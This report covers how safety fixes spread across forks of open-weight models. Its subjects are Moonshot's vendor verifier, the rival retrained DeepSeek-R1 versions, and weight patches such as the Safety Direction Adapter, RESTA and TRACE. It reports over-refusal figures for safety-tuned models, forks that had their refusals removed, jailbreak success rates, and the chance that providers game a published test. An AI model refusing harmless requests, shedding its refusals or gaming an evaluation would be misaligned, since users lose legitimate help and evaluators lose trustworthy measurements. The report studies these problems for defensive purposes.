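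Unsloth is not among the top ten accounts by download share, the last of which has 2.2%, but Hugging Face ranks it third as a source of derivatives. Presumably many of its users build their own models from its files, so its corrections can spread further than its download share suggests. A repackager can also spread a safety fine-tune by quantizing it, as happened with Microsoft's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1.

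High download counts bring a repackager attention, and its past corrections give people a reason to trust the next one. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) had explained faults in three companies' models before Phi-4 appeared. One was Llama 3's use of the same marker for padding and for the end of a text, a mistake Unsloth found again in Phi-4. By January 2025 Microsoft had good reason to read Unsloth's post closely, though it still ran its own tests and made its own decision.

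### Moonshot's public test of other companies' copies

Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K2, can correct its own repository but not the copies that other companies run on their servers. Many users reach the model through these companies, which sell access to it. Moonshot publishes a test of how closely the companies' copies match its own service, and names the companies in the results.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and compares two things. The first is whether the provider's copy calls a tool when Moonshot's does:

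precision = calls made by both ÷ calls made by the provider

recall = calls made by both ÷ calls made by Moonshot

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The second is the share of the provider's calls that fit the required format. After corrections, the vLLM setup described earlier had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. Of its 1,325 calls, 1,007 (76%) fit the required format.

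Language models vary from run to run, so even Moonshot's official service doesn't reproduce its own results perfectly. Its repeated runs of a version called K2 Thinking averaged an F1 of 76%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. In Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025, two of the thirteen outside services and programs fell short, with NovitaAI at 72.22% and Chutes at 68.10%. For the earlier K2-0905, which had a threshold of 80%, Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. All of Groq's calls had a valid format, but it made them at different points than Moonshot's own model did. Together passed on timing for both versions, but 28% of its K2-0905 calls had an invalid format.

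The test has led to at least one correction, and part of the fault was Moonshot's. The vLLM investigation found that vLLM, for security reasons, ignored the option for opening the model's turn because of how Moonshot's files declared it. The template also mishandled empty messages. Moonshot fixed both problems on Hugging Face, and valid tool calls rose from 218 to 971 or 1,007 (the post gives both figures). The post recommends using copies of the model made after two specific updates.

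The test measures the software around the model as well as the model itself, so a low score doesn't always mean that a provider has a bad copy. Moonshot's service uses an extra component that prevents the model from calling tools missing from the current request, and vLLM had no equivalent. Two companies could therefore run identical weights and templates and still get different scores. Moonshot sensibly recommends that providers add similar controls.

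Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, competing with the companies it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way to choose a provider and promotes Moonshot's own service on the same page. Outsiders can check some of the work because Moonshot has published the scoring program and half of the test requests, though a provider could tune its service to those requests. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the test for another evaluation toolkit.

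Moonshot has since expanded the test. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, covering settings, images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot included the mathematics check partly because short tests can miss damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard and gives providers early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

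None of the six checks counts refusals. A provider could pass them all with a copy that had lost its safety training, as long as the copy still read images, solved the problems and called tools at the right moments. Moonshot could add a seventh check that sends harmful requests and similar harmless ones to each provider, then compares the refusals with those of Moonshot's own service. Moonshot already has the scoring program and a list of providers, so most of the extra work would be choosing the requests.

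## DeepSeek-R1: rival retrained versions of one model

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Users can read both the chain of thought and the answer. The full model has 671 billion weights, too many for most people to run, so DeepSeek also distilled it into six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. These have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights.

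People found two different faults in R1. It refused to discuss many subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government, and *R1dacted* (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably set off such refusals. It was also too willing to help with harmful requests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper rates safety much higher with DeepSeek's separate risk control system switched on, but anyone who runs the bare weights has to supply a similar system themselves.

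Several outsiders retrained R1 to correct what they saw as its faults. Each correction produced a new set of weights, which a corrected template does not, so users had to choose between whole models.

### Perplexity removes the political refusals

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025. According to the company's account, reproduced in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts first listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise those topics in several languages and ran it over questions that users had agreed to let it train on, which produced 40,000 prompts.

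Each prompt also needed a good answer with reasoning attached. Perplexity found these hard to get and has not disclosed its exact sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. That matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work on another model. Soon after the release, a Hugging Face user asked the company to consider publishing the data, in Jefeng's *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*

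Perplexity tested its retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, scored by people and language models. The company reports on its model page, *R1 1776*, that the model discusses the censored subjects and matches R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

Perplexity also made a 70-billion-weight version from one of the distilled models. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that its behaviour depended on how precisely the weights were stored. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the model described the protests when stored at 16 bits but refused to answer at 8 bits. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics in all, and the 16-bit model refused none of them.

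Perplexity had tested the 16-bit model but served the 8-bit one to paying customers, as one of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues. The company had corrected this by 8 April 2025. Although Perplexity controlled the fork, the fix and the service, the fix failed to reach users for a while because nobody had tested the version they were using.

### Microsoft adds refusals as well

Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, appeared on GitHub's model service on 17 April 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft wanted it to answer the blocked political questions and refuse harmful requests more often. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model for Microsoft, describe two sets of training data. The first had about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. Microsoft collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated the questions, and had R1 and its internal models draft the answers and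 reasoning. The second had 110,000 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests. These came from the published training data for Tulu 3, an open model.

Microsoft compared its model with both R1 and R1 1776. The figures below come from its catalogue page, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*.

| Microsoft's measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
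| Quality of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful content in answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful content in reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

The results in the first two rows come from Microsoft's own set of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and an internal Microsoft model graded the quality, so they deserve some caution. But Microsoft had no reason to flatter Perplexity, so its 99.1% for R1 1776 is decent support for Perplexity's main claim. The drop in Chinese mathematics is a drawback that Perplexity doesn't mention on its page.

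The harm figures come from 320 queries in HarmBench, a public test set, and a public classifier judged the responses. The fall from 44.1% to 20.9% is real progress, but much of it concerns copyright. MAI-DS-R1 gave 74 fewer harmful answers than R1. Microsoft doesn't give the number of queries in each category, but its published rates fit 80 copyright queries. On that estimate, requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics account for 39 of the 74, and the rate of harmful answers to the other queries fell from about 34% to 19%. The rate fell from 35.7% to 14.3% for chemical and biological threats, but only from 51.9% to 38.5% for cybercrime.

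In Microsoft's test, R1 1776 gave harmful answers to only 13 more of the 320 queries than R1 did, and its reasoning contained less harmful material. The test therefore doesn't establish that removing the political refusals weakened its other refusals. Microsoft's published results also don't include a test of over-refusal, the obvious check after training a model on 110,000 examples meant to make it refuse more.

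### The Chinese safety versions

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University, the company RealAI and two other universities, did run that check in *RealSafe-R1*, and the results were bad for the small models. They gave R1 harmful prompts and told it to refuse when it noticed a clear risk, then kept only the refusals. This produced 15,000 examples, 5,000 of them for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They retrained the distilled models, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on these examples. Training took only one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 117 updates to the weights.

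In the team's tests, the 32-billion-parameter model fully refused 81.0% of unsafe prompts, up from 26.5%. The rate rose from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7-billion model and from 18% to 72% for the smallest. The 32-billion model's harm score under one automated jailbreak, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.27. Average scores for mathematics, science, programming and truthfulness barely changed. But the 32-billion model also fully refused 18.8% of safe prompts, up from 4.8%.

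The paper calls this a slight increase, which is hard to accept when the model refuses almost nine in ten safe prompts. Those prompts come from a test made up of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The training data probably explains much of the problem. It consisted entirely of harmful prompts answered with refusals, so it included no suspicious-looking requests that the models should answer.

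Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, retrained the full R1 and all six distilled models. They used about 50,000 examples, mixing safety instructions with ordinary reasoning so that the models would keep their abilities. On the company's Chinese-language safety test, refusals of risky questions rose by 18.39% and correct identification of risky content by 10.72%. Harmful answers fell by only 1.45%, but the distilled models had given harmful answers to at most 7.13% of the questions before retraining.

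The same study found that distillation had undone some earlier safety work. DeepSeek had trained six Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and four of them became worse at recognising risky content. One Qwen model's score fell from 91.64% to 81.88%. Alibaba had trained that ability into the model, and distillation unintentionally weakened it.

China Unicom called its full-sized model DeepSeek-R1-Safe. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released a different model under the same name. Their project page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes Chinese and English training data based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". They trained the full R1 on worked examples of safe reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses. Baptista reports for Reuters that the training used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and that DeepSeek had no apparent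 involvement.

Huawei claims that the model is nearly 100% successful at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that, by the makers' own figures, the model also blocks nearly all of 14 common kinds of malicious request. It blocks only a little over 40% of jailbreaks, so most attempts to disguise a request would succeed.

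### What counts as a fix

Perplexity and Microsoft count a factual answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a success, but Huawei counts it as a failure, so no single change to R1 could satisfy all three companies.

Perplexity argues that R1 can give the facts but refuses to, which makes it unreliable for research on China, and a user who doesn't know the subject can't tell what is missing. Removing those refusals makes the model more honest, but it is a safety fix only in a loose sense, because it doesn't stop the model from helping someone commit fraud.

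Huawei's version can be defended on legal grounds. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, so a Chinese company that put R1 1776 in a public chatbot would risk breaking the rules. Microsoft warns operators in its model card that its model's political answers may conflict with local law. A company deploying a model in China can reasonably treat compliance as a condition of offering a product at all. But the rule protects the government from discussion and leaves readers who want to know what happened in 1989 worse off.

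The RealSafe-R1 team and several other groups focus on making R1 refuse requests that could hurt people. Most developers accept this aim, and *R1dacted* calls these refusals "global censorship" because they are much the same across companies, unlike R1's "local" political refusals. Some requests are hard to place in either category. In the RealSafe paper's opening example of R1 going wrong, a user wants to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1 noted in its reasoning that the event might be a protest in a country with repressive laws, then gave advice about encrypted messaging. The paper treats the request as having illegal intent, but Perplexity's experts might well have classed a refusal as censorship.

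Still, these groups disagree about only part of the training. Microsoft, the RealSafe-R1 team, China Unicom and Huawei all trained their models to refuse help with crimes, which most deployers in either country would want. If a developer published this training separately from the political training, people who disagree about Tiananmen could use the same fix. Combining the two makes it harder for deployers to see what they are adopting. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* (2025), the model's page on a marketplace for access to AI models, describes Microsoft's 350,000 examples as "safety-alignment samples", although they taught the model to answer blocked questions.

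### Who used the retrained models

On 17 November 2025, Hugging Face listed 57,030 downloads of Perplexity's R1 1776 over the preceding month. On 18 October, it had listed 284 for Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, and no company was serving that model through the site. MAI-DS-R1's better scores on harmful requests evidently didn't attract many downloads. Perplexity had released its model two months earlier and had a simpler selling point.

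R1 1776 was also forked into 11 fine-tunes, 12 quantized versions, an adapter and a merge. The same page appears to list it as one of 285 fine-tunes of R1, but does not give a download count for R1. Judging by the number of fine-tunes, people who built on R1 mostly started from DeepSeek's weights, and their models have neither company's changes.

The download figures are an unreliable measure of use. At 16 bits per weight, R1 1776 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, and very few people have the machines to run it. If all 57,030 downloads in a month were complete copies, they would come to more than 75,000 terabytes, so it is much more likely that many were automated, partial or repeated. The counts can also be too low. The count for MAI-DS-R1 leaves out people who used it through Microsoft's Azure service or downloaded copies from repackagers. Huawei and Zhejiang University put their model on ModelScope,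 a Chinese host, so Hugging Face's figures would miss those downloads.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to companies running AI models, lists MAI-DS-R1 as released on 21 April 2025 and says that no provider has served it since 12 December 2025, less than eight months later. Anyone with enough hardware could still run Microsoft's weights, but customers who depended on OpenRouter lost access to the fix.

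### R1-0528 and the lapse of the fixes

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, in late May 2025, about six weeks after MAI-DS-R1. The update kept R1's architecture and reasoned much better. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google*, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%.

In the notation used for Heron, let *base* be the original R1, *m* Microsoft's changes and *n* DeepSeek's changes for the update. Microsoft's model is base + m, and the new release is base + n, without m. Users therefore had to choose between Microsoft's fix and DeepSeek's better reasoning. They face the same choice with every later release, and the gap in ability grows each time, so a safety fine-tune loses users even if it still works as well as it did at first.

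As with Heron, somebody could add m to the new release or repeat the safety training on it. Adding m requires testing a model of this size, and Huawei and Zhejiang University say that just running theirs takes at least eight servers. Anyone can repeat the training with Tulu 3's refusal examples, but for the political questions they would need Perplexity's undisclosed answers, Microsoft's internally developed set, or a set of their own.

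Neither company appears to have repeated its training on R1-0528. Microsoft has since turned to its own models. It stresses in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) that it does not distill from other labs, so it has little reason to maintain a corrected DeepSeek.

DeepSeek has shown no public sign of adopting any of the outside work either, and on political subjects it moved in the opposite direction. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), drawing on tests by the website SpeechMap, describes R1-0528 as a step towards tighter political control. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in December 2025 that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, a group that included the original R1. CAISI's parent department openly campaigns against reliance on Chinese AI, but China Media Project reached a similar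 view separately. DeepSeek could hardly have accepted Perplexity's change, because the content rules apply to DeepSeek too.

DeepSeek faced no comparable obstacle to adding refusals of harmful requests, and it may have added some. In September 2025 CAISI found R1-0528 the most secure of three DeepSeek models, ahead of the original R1 and V3.1. But even R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. No evidence links the improvement to outsiders' training data. Even DeepSeek's own gains didn't carry over to its next model, since V3.1 came out after R1-0528 and did worse.

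The distilled models received more attention than the full R1, presumably because they cost much less to retrain. RealSafe-R1 and the China Unicom set are retrained distilled models, and UCSC-VLAA's *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B* lists others, including one with 32 billion weights. Those were retrained on a safety dataset of just 1,000 examples that Wang, Tu and colleagues built in *STAR-1*. All of these are separate forks, so people who download a distilled model from DeepSeek don't get the fix unless they know to look for it under another name.

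The small models also changed more at the next release than the full model did. *DeepSeek R1's Update Leads All Open Models* describes a new 8-billion-parameter model, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, built on Qwen3, whereas the earlier 8-billion-parameter model was built on Llama. The two have different architectures, so a list of safety changes to the old model's weights can't be applied to the new one. Even a patch designed to work on many forks requires them to share a base.

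## Safety Direction Adapter: one patch for many forks of the same base

Each corrected version of R1 was a complete model, so it didn't help people already running another fork of R1. Another approach is to make one patch per base model and offer it to every fork of that base. In the notation used for Heron, somebody computes s once, from the base alone, and each deployer adds it to their own base + d. Han and Takahashi (2026) tried this in *Safety Direction Adapter* on forks that other people had published on Hugging Face, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested such patches on forks they had trained themselves. Both work at NICT, a Japanese national research institute for communications technology.

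### How safe the forks were before the patch

Han and Takahashi first surveyed the forks that a patch would have to repair. Using Hugging Face's family records for 7 January 2026, they ranked recent models of 1 to 2 billion weights by number of fine-tunes. They then collected the 2,688 forks tagged as fine-tunes or adapters of the top four models: Llama-3.2-1B, a small DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. A keyword search left 1,298 forks whose pages mentioned training methods or safety. A language model checked those pages and found the fork's task on 1,067, the training method on 1,060, the training data on 362, and any safety aim or measure on 147.

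The researchers hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented forks, keeping only the Llama and Qwen families. The study covers 14 models, 11 of them forks. Two more are the "instruct" versions of Llama and Qwen, which Meta and Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and which serve as the standard for comparison. The last is Meta's Llama-3.2-1B before that training. The selection favours forks with good descriptions and deliberately includes some whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data, so its averages are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole.

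The models answered 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, which yield four scores from 0 to 100. A high score is good on all of them:

- Safety is how often the model declines harmful requests, averaged over five benchmarks.
- Cyber is how often it declines to help with hacking, also over five.
- Acceptance is how often it answers harmless requests, most of which sound suspicious, over three. A low score means over-refusal.
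- Ability is how often it gets questions of knowledge and reasoning right, over two.

A model that refused everything would score 100 on safety and cyber and zero on acceptance, so the first two scores mean little without the third. The overall score is the plain average of the four.

The table gives each fork's difference from its instruct version, in points.

| Fork and purpose | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | Ability | Average |
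|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.2-1B* | | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO, conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 | −14.3 |
| APIGen-FC, calling functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 | −3.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, calling functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 | −3.8 |
| Abliterated, refusals removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| code-instruct, programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 | −1.2 |
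| Vikhr-Instruct, following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 | +3.0 |
| CyberXP, assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 | +3.7 |
| *Qwen3-1.7B* | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder, programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 | −13.8 |
| DynaGuard, checking text against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 | −10.1 |
| hh_harmful, trained on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 | −6.1 |
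| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, calling functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

A fork's stated purpose predicts its safety score poorly. Aegis-SFT-DPO's maker trained it on an NVIDIA content-safety dataset, yet it has the worst safety score of the eleven relative to its base. Vikhr-Instruct's page has no safety note, but the fork became safer than Meta's own model. The fork whose maker set out to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points.

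According to the paper, the Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points on safety and 4.8 on cyber. That average covers eight models, because Han and Takahashi count Meta's raw model among the forks to see whether the patch helps it too. The raw model scores 17.5 points below the instruct version on safety, but this gap isn't a loss, because the raw model never had the higher score. Excluding the raw model, the average loss is 3.1 points on safety and 0.6 on cyber.

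Even that may overstate the effect of fine-tuning. The study also records how far one weight matrix in each model lies from the same matrix in the instruct version. For five of the seven Llama forks, the distance is between 0.9% and 3.8%. For Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct it is 18.3%, the same as for Meta's raw model. The makers of those two forks very probably started from the raw model, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. If so, their training didn't weaken any of Meta's safeguards. The other five forks lost 0.9 points of safety on average and gained 5.6 on cyber.

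This doesn't make Aegis-SFT-DPO any safer to deploy, but it does mean that "fine-tuning erodes safety" is a poor description of the Llama results. Someone choosing a Llama fork would learn more by asking which version its maker started with.

The Qwen forks, by contrast, had a slightly higher average safety score than Alibaba's instruct version, but their acceptance fell by 20.1 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC refused more harmful requests than its base, but also far more harmless ones, so some of its apparent safety is probably just a general tendency to refuse. DynaGuard's low scores are weak evidence about chat models because it is a guard model, trained to judge text against rules, and its replies to ordinary questions tend to be odd.

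Medical models show similarly mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical fine-tunes with general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had fewer violations than their counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical forks did consistently better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse.

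In the NICT set-up, every model ran with the same system prompt, with instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely. A deployer who uses the fork's own template, or leaves those instructions out, may get a different refusal rate, which limits how far the scores apply to real use.

### Extracting, packaging and applying the patch

A language model represents each piece of a prompt as a list of numbers, and each of its layers adds to those numbers. By the end of the prompt, the numbers contain information about the request, including whether it looks harmful. The adapter strengthens this harmfulness signal.

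Han and Takahashi first extract the signal's direction. They give the instruct version thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and record the list at the end of each one. They average the lists for each group, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 7) for harmful prompts and (2, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8), a direction with length 1. In the version the paper features most, each layer has its own v.

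The second step packages the direction as a change to the weights:

dW = k v (vᵀ W)

W is one of the base model's weight matrices (grids of numbers) that write into the running list, and dW is the matrix of changes to add to it. The direction v is a column of numbers, vᵀ is the same numbers written as a row, and k sets the strength. Multiplying vᵀ by W gives a row showing how strongly each input to W pushes the output in the direction v. Multiplying v by that row gives a full matrix, which k then scales.

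Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 0.2. For W, use the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged and has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then vᵀ W is simply (0.6, 0.8), and the rows of dW are

0.2 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.072, 0.096)

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.096, 0.128)

The patched matrix, W + dW, has rows (1.072, 0.096) and (0.096, 1.128). It maps the input (0.6, 0.8), which points along v, to (0.72, 0.96), which is 20% longer. It leaves the input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, unchanged. So in the base model, the patch increases the part of W's output along v by the fraction k and leaves the rest unchanged.

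Both rows of dW are multiples of (0.6, 0.8). At any size, the rows of dW are all multiples of a single row, so the file only has to store one column and one row per matrix. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, that is 4,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Standard software can load the file like any other adapter.

To apply the patch, a deployer adds dW to the matching matrix in the fork, which requires no training and no access to the fork's training data. Making the patch also takes little compute, since extraction for a small model takes one to two minutes on a single older data-centre GPU. Han and Takahashi set k to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the large ones, after checking on a few prompts that the models still produced normal text.

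The leftover term i from the Heron example still applies. The base supplies both v and W, so the 20% amplification is exact only for the base, and a fork's own training may have changed how it represents a harmful request. The study measured this change by extracting a direction from each fork and comparing it with the base's. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama models.

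The patch did not work best where the directions matched most closely. Aegis-SFT-DPO, with a match of 0.18, gained 6.5 points in its average score, while Vikhr-Instruct, with a match of 0.98, lost 1.8. A deployer therefore can't compare directions instead of testing the patched fork.

### How much of the loss the patch recovered

Han and Takahashi compare the patch's gain with what the forks had lost:

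gap recovery = 100 × (patched fork − unpatched fork) ÷ (base − unpatched fork)

The Llama group averaged 50.9 on safety before the patch, 4.9 points below the 55.8 of Meta's instruct version. The patch added 8.5 points, or 173% of that gap, so the patched models scored higher on safety, on average, than Meta's own. Across all four scores, the patch added 2.3 points, or 55% of a 4.2-point gap. For Qwen, it added 2.8 points, or 36% of a 7.7-point gap.

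These percentages can mislead when the gap is small. The Qwen forks had lost 2.3 points on cyber and the patch added 9.0, for a gap recovery of nearly 400%. The table below gives the changes in points, which are easier to interpret. Each upper row compares the unpatched forks with their instruct version, and the row beneath it shows the effect of the patch.

| Group | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | Ability | Average |
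|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, unpatched | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| Effect of the patch | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen 1.7B, unpatched | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| Effect of the patch | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 8B, unpatched | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 | −6.0 |
| Effect of the patch | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 27B, unpatched | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 | −3.6 |
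| Effect of the patch | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patch mostly adds refusals, even when the forks had lost something else. Qwen's small forks already refused too many harmless requests, and the patch made that slightly worse. On the 8-billion-weight Llama forks, it recovered only about 10% of the overall gap. On the 27-billion-weight Qwen forks, acceptance of harmless requests fell by more than safety rose, and the average score went down. The patch helped these two groups of larger forks least, though they are closer to the models a company would put in a product. Each group has only four forks.

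Some loss of acceptance is hard to avoid, because a pharmacist who wants to spot forged prescriptions may ask the same question, in the same words, as a person who wants to forge one. The model has only the words to go on, so making it more likely to refuse the forger also makes it more likely to refuse the pharmacist. But the amount of acceptance lost for each point of safety gained depends on the patch's design, and the study tested six versions. The most aggressive version for Qwen's small forks used a single direction for all layers with k = 1. It raised the cyber score by 26.8 points but cut acceptance to 4.6, meaning the patched forks refused about 95% of the harmless requests.

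The choice of harmless prompts in the extraction step matters too. The main version uses suspicious-sounding prompts and general-knowledge questions. Han and Takahashi replaced these with everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and retested two forks that had done badly. On Vikhr-Instruct, the patch's effect on acceptance changed from −4.8 points to +1.2. On hh_harmful, it changed from −4.2 to +4.5, but the safety gain fell from 4.6 points to 1.6. The everyday prompts may not be better in general, since the test covered only two forks picked for their poor results, but a version built from them looks well worth testing on the rest.

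A bigger doubt concerns the scoring. Three language models judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the majority decided. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 replies, less than the 25% expected if each had picked between two labels at random. They agreed much more often on multiple-choice answers, so they weren't guessing, but they evidently applied different standards to open-ended replies.

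The measured safety gain depends on which model judges the replies. With two of the eight Llama models left out for data-quality reasons, the gain is 12.1 points under the Qwen judge alone, while the change is −0.1 under either the Llama or the Gemma judge. For the small Qwen forks, safety falls by 22 points under the Gemma judge but rises by 3.5 under the majority vote. The paper reports these reversals and calls its point scores "directional". It also describes individual scoring mistakes, such as counting a reply that opened with an apology and a refusal as a successful attack.

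The before-and-after examples show real changes. In one, Qwen3-1.7B started to describe how to make a nerve agent without the patch and declined with it. The patch probably makes many models refuse more, but the judging isn't precise enough to support a figure like 173%. The small models' ability scores are also weak evidence. Llama's instruct version scores 16.9, while random guessing would earn about 25% on the four-option questions that make up half of that score.

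About 60% of each benchmark's prompts went into building the patch, and the other 40% into testing it. The test requests are fixed and closely resemble the ones used to build the patch. Nobody tried rewording a request until the patched model complied, as a determined attacker would, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch would withstand such an attack.

### RESTA, SafetyLock and a patch that is learned

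Two older methods also reuse one safety fix across many forks. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) proposed RESTA, the plainest form of base + d + s. RESTA takes a safe model and a deliberately unsafe copy of it, and subtracts the copy's weights from the safe model's to get a safety vector. It then adds half of that vector to a fork. If a weight is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.30 in the unsafe copy, every fork gets 0.10 added to that weight.

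In the RESTA paper, researchers tested the method on versions of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that they had retrained themselves, using data in three languages as well as code and mathematics. RESTA reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in versions retrained with an adapter, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in versions with all the weights retrained.

SafetyLock, introduced in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), adjusts a model's attention heads while it runs. These are the parts that pull in information from earlier text. For each head, the team trained a simple classifier to tell safe replies from unsafe ones by the head's activity. They kept the heads where the classifier worked best, 24 of them in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3. SafetyLock shifts the activity of those heads towards their pattern for safe replies each time the model produces a piece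 of text. A deployer can instead build this shift permanently into the weights. On a fork that the team had trained on harmful examples, harmful replies fell from 70% to 3.3%.

Han and Takahashi ran both methods on the Llama 1B group with the same prompts and judges. The figures are changes from the unpatched forks.

| Method | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance | Ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
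| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

The new adapter and RESTA tie on the average. RESTA adds less safety but makes the forks answer slightly more harmless requests. Because the judges are so noisy, a gap of two or three points between the methods is weak evidence of a real difference. The new adapter's clearer advantage is its small size, since RESTA's vector has an entry for every weight it changes.

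SafetyLock did far worse in NICT's test than in its own paper, where Zhu and colleagues found that the rate of normal responses to harmless prompts fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, because Zhu and colleagues used everyday instructions from Alpaca, which barely test over-refusal, while NICT used harmless requests that sound dangerous. NICT also tested much smaller models and applied SafetyLock at one fixed strength. A gentler setting might have led to fewer refusals, but the result still shows the risk of relying on a patch's own published test.

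In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train their patch instead of calculating it. They first train a copy of the base model a little on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, as a careless or malicious customer might. Then they freeze the copy and train a small adapter that makes the copy refuse harmful requests while still doing ordinary tasks. They alternate the two stages, so the adapter has to correct a copy that becomes steadily less safe. They can then add the finished adapter to any fork of that base.

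Li and colleagues report tests on two models of 8 and 9 billion weights, which they had retrained with various harmful and mixed datasets. The patched forks gave safe replies at least 94% of the time, and accuracy on the forks' own tasks stayed within 1.7 points. RESTA was inconsistent in the same experiments. It raised the share of safe replies from 18% to 99% for a Llama model trained on one harmful dataset, but only from 10% to 15% for another. When the team increased RESTA's strength, safe replies from a harmful fork reached 74.4%, but a harmless fork's score for summarising dialogues fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

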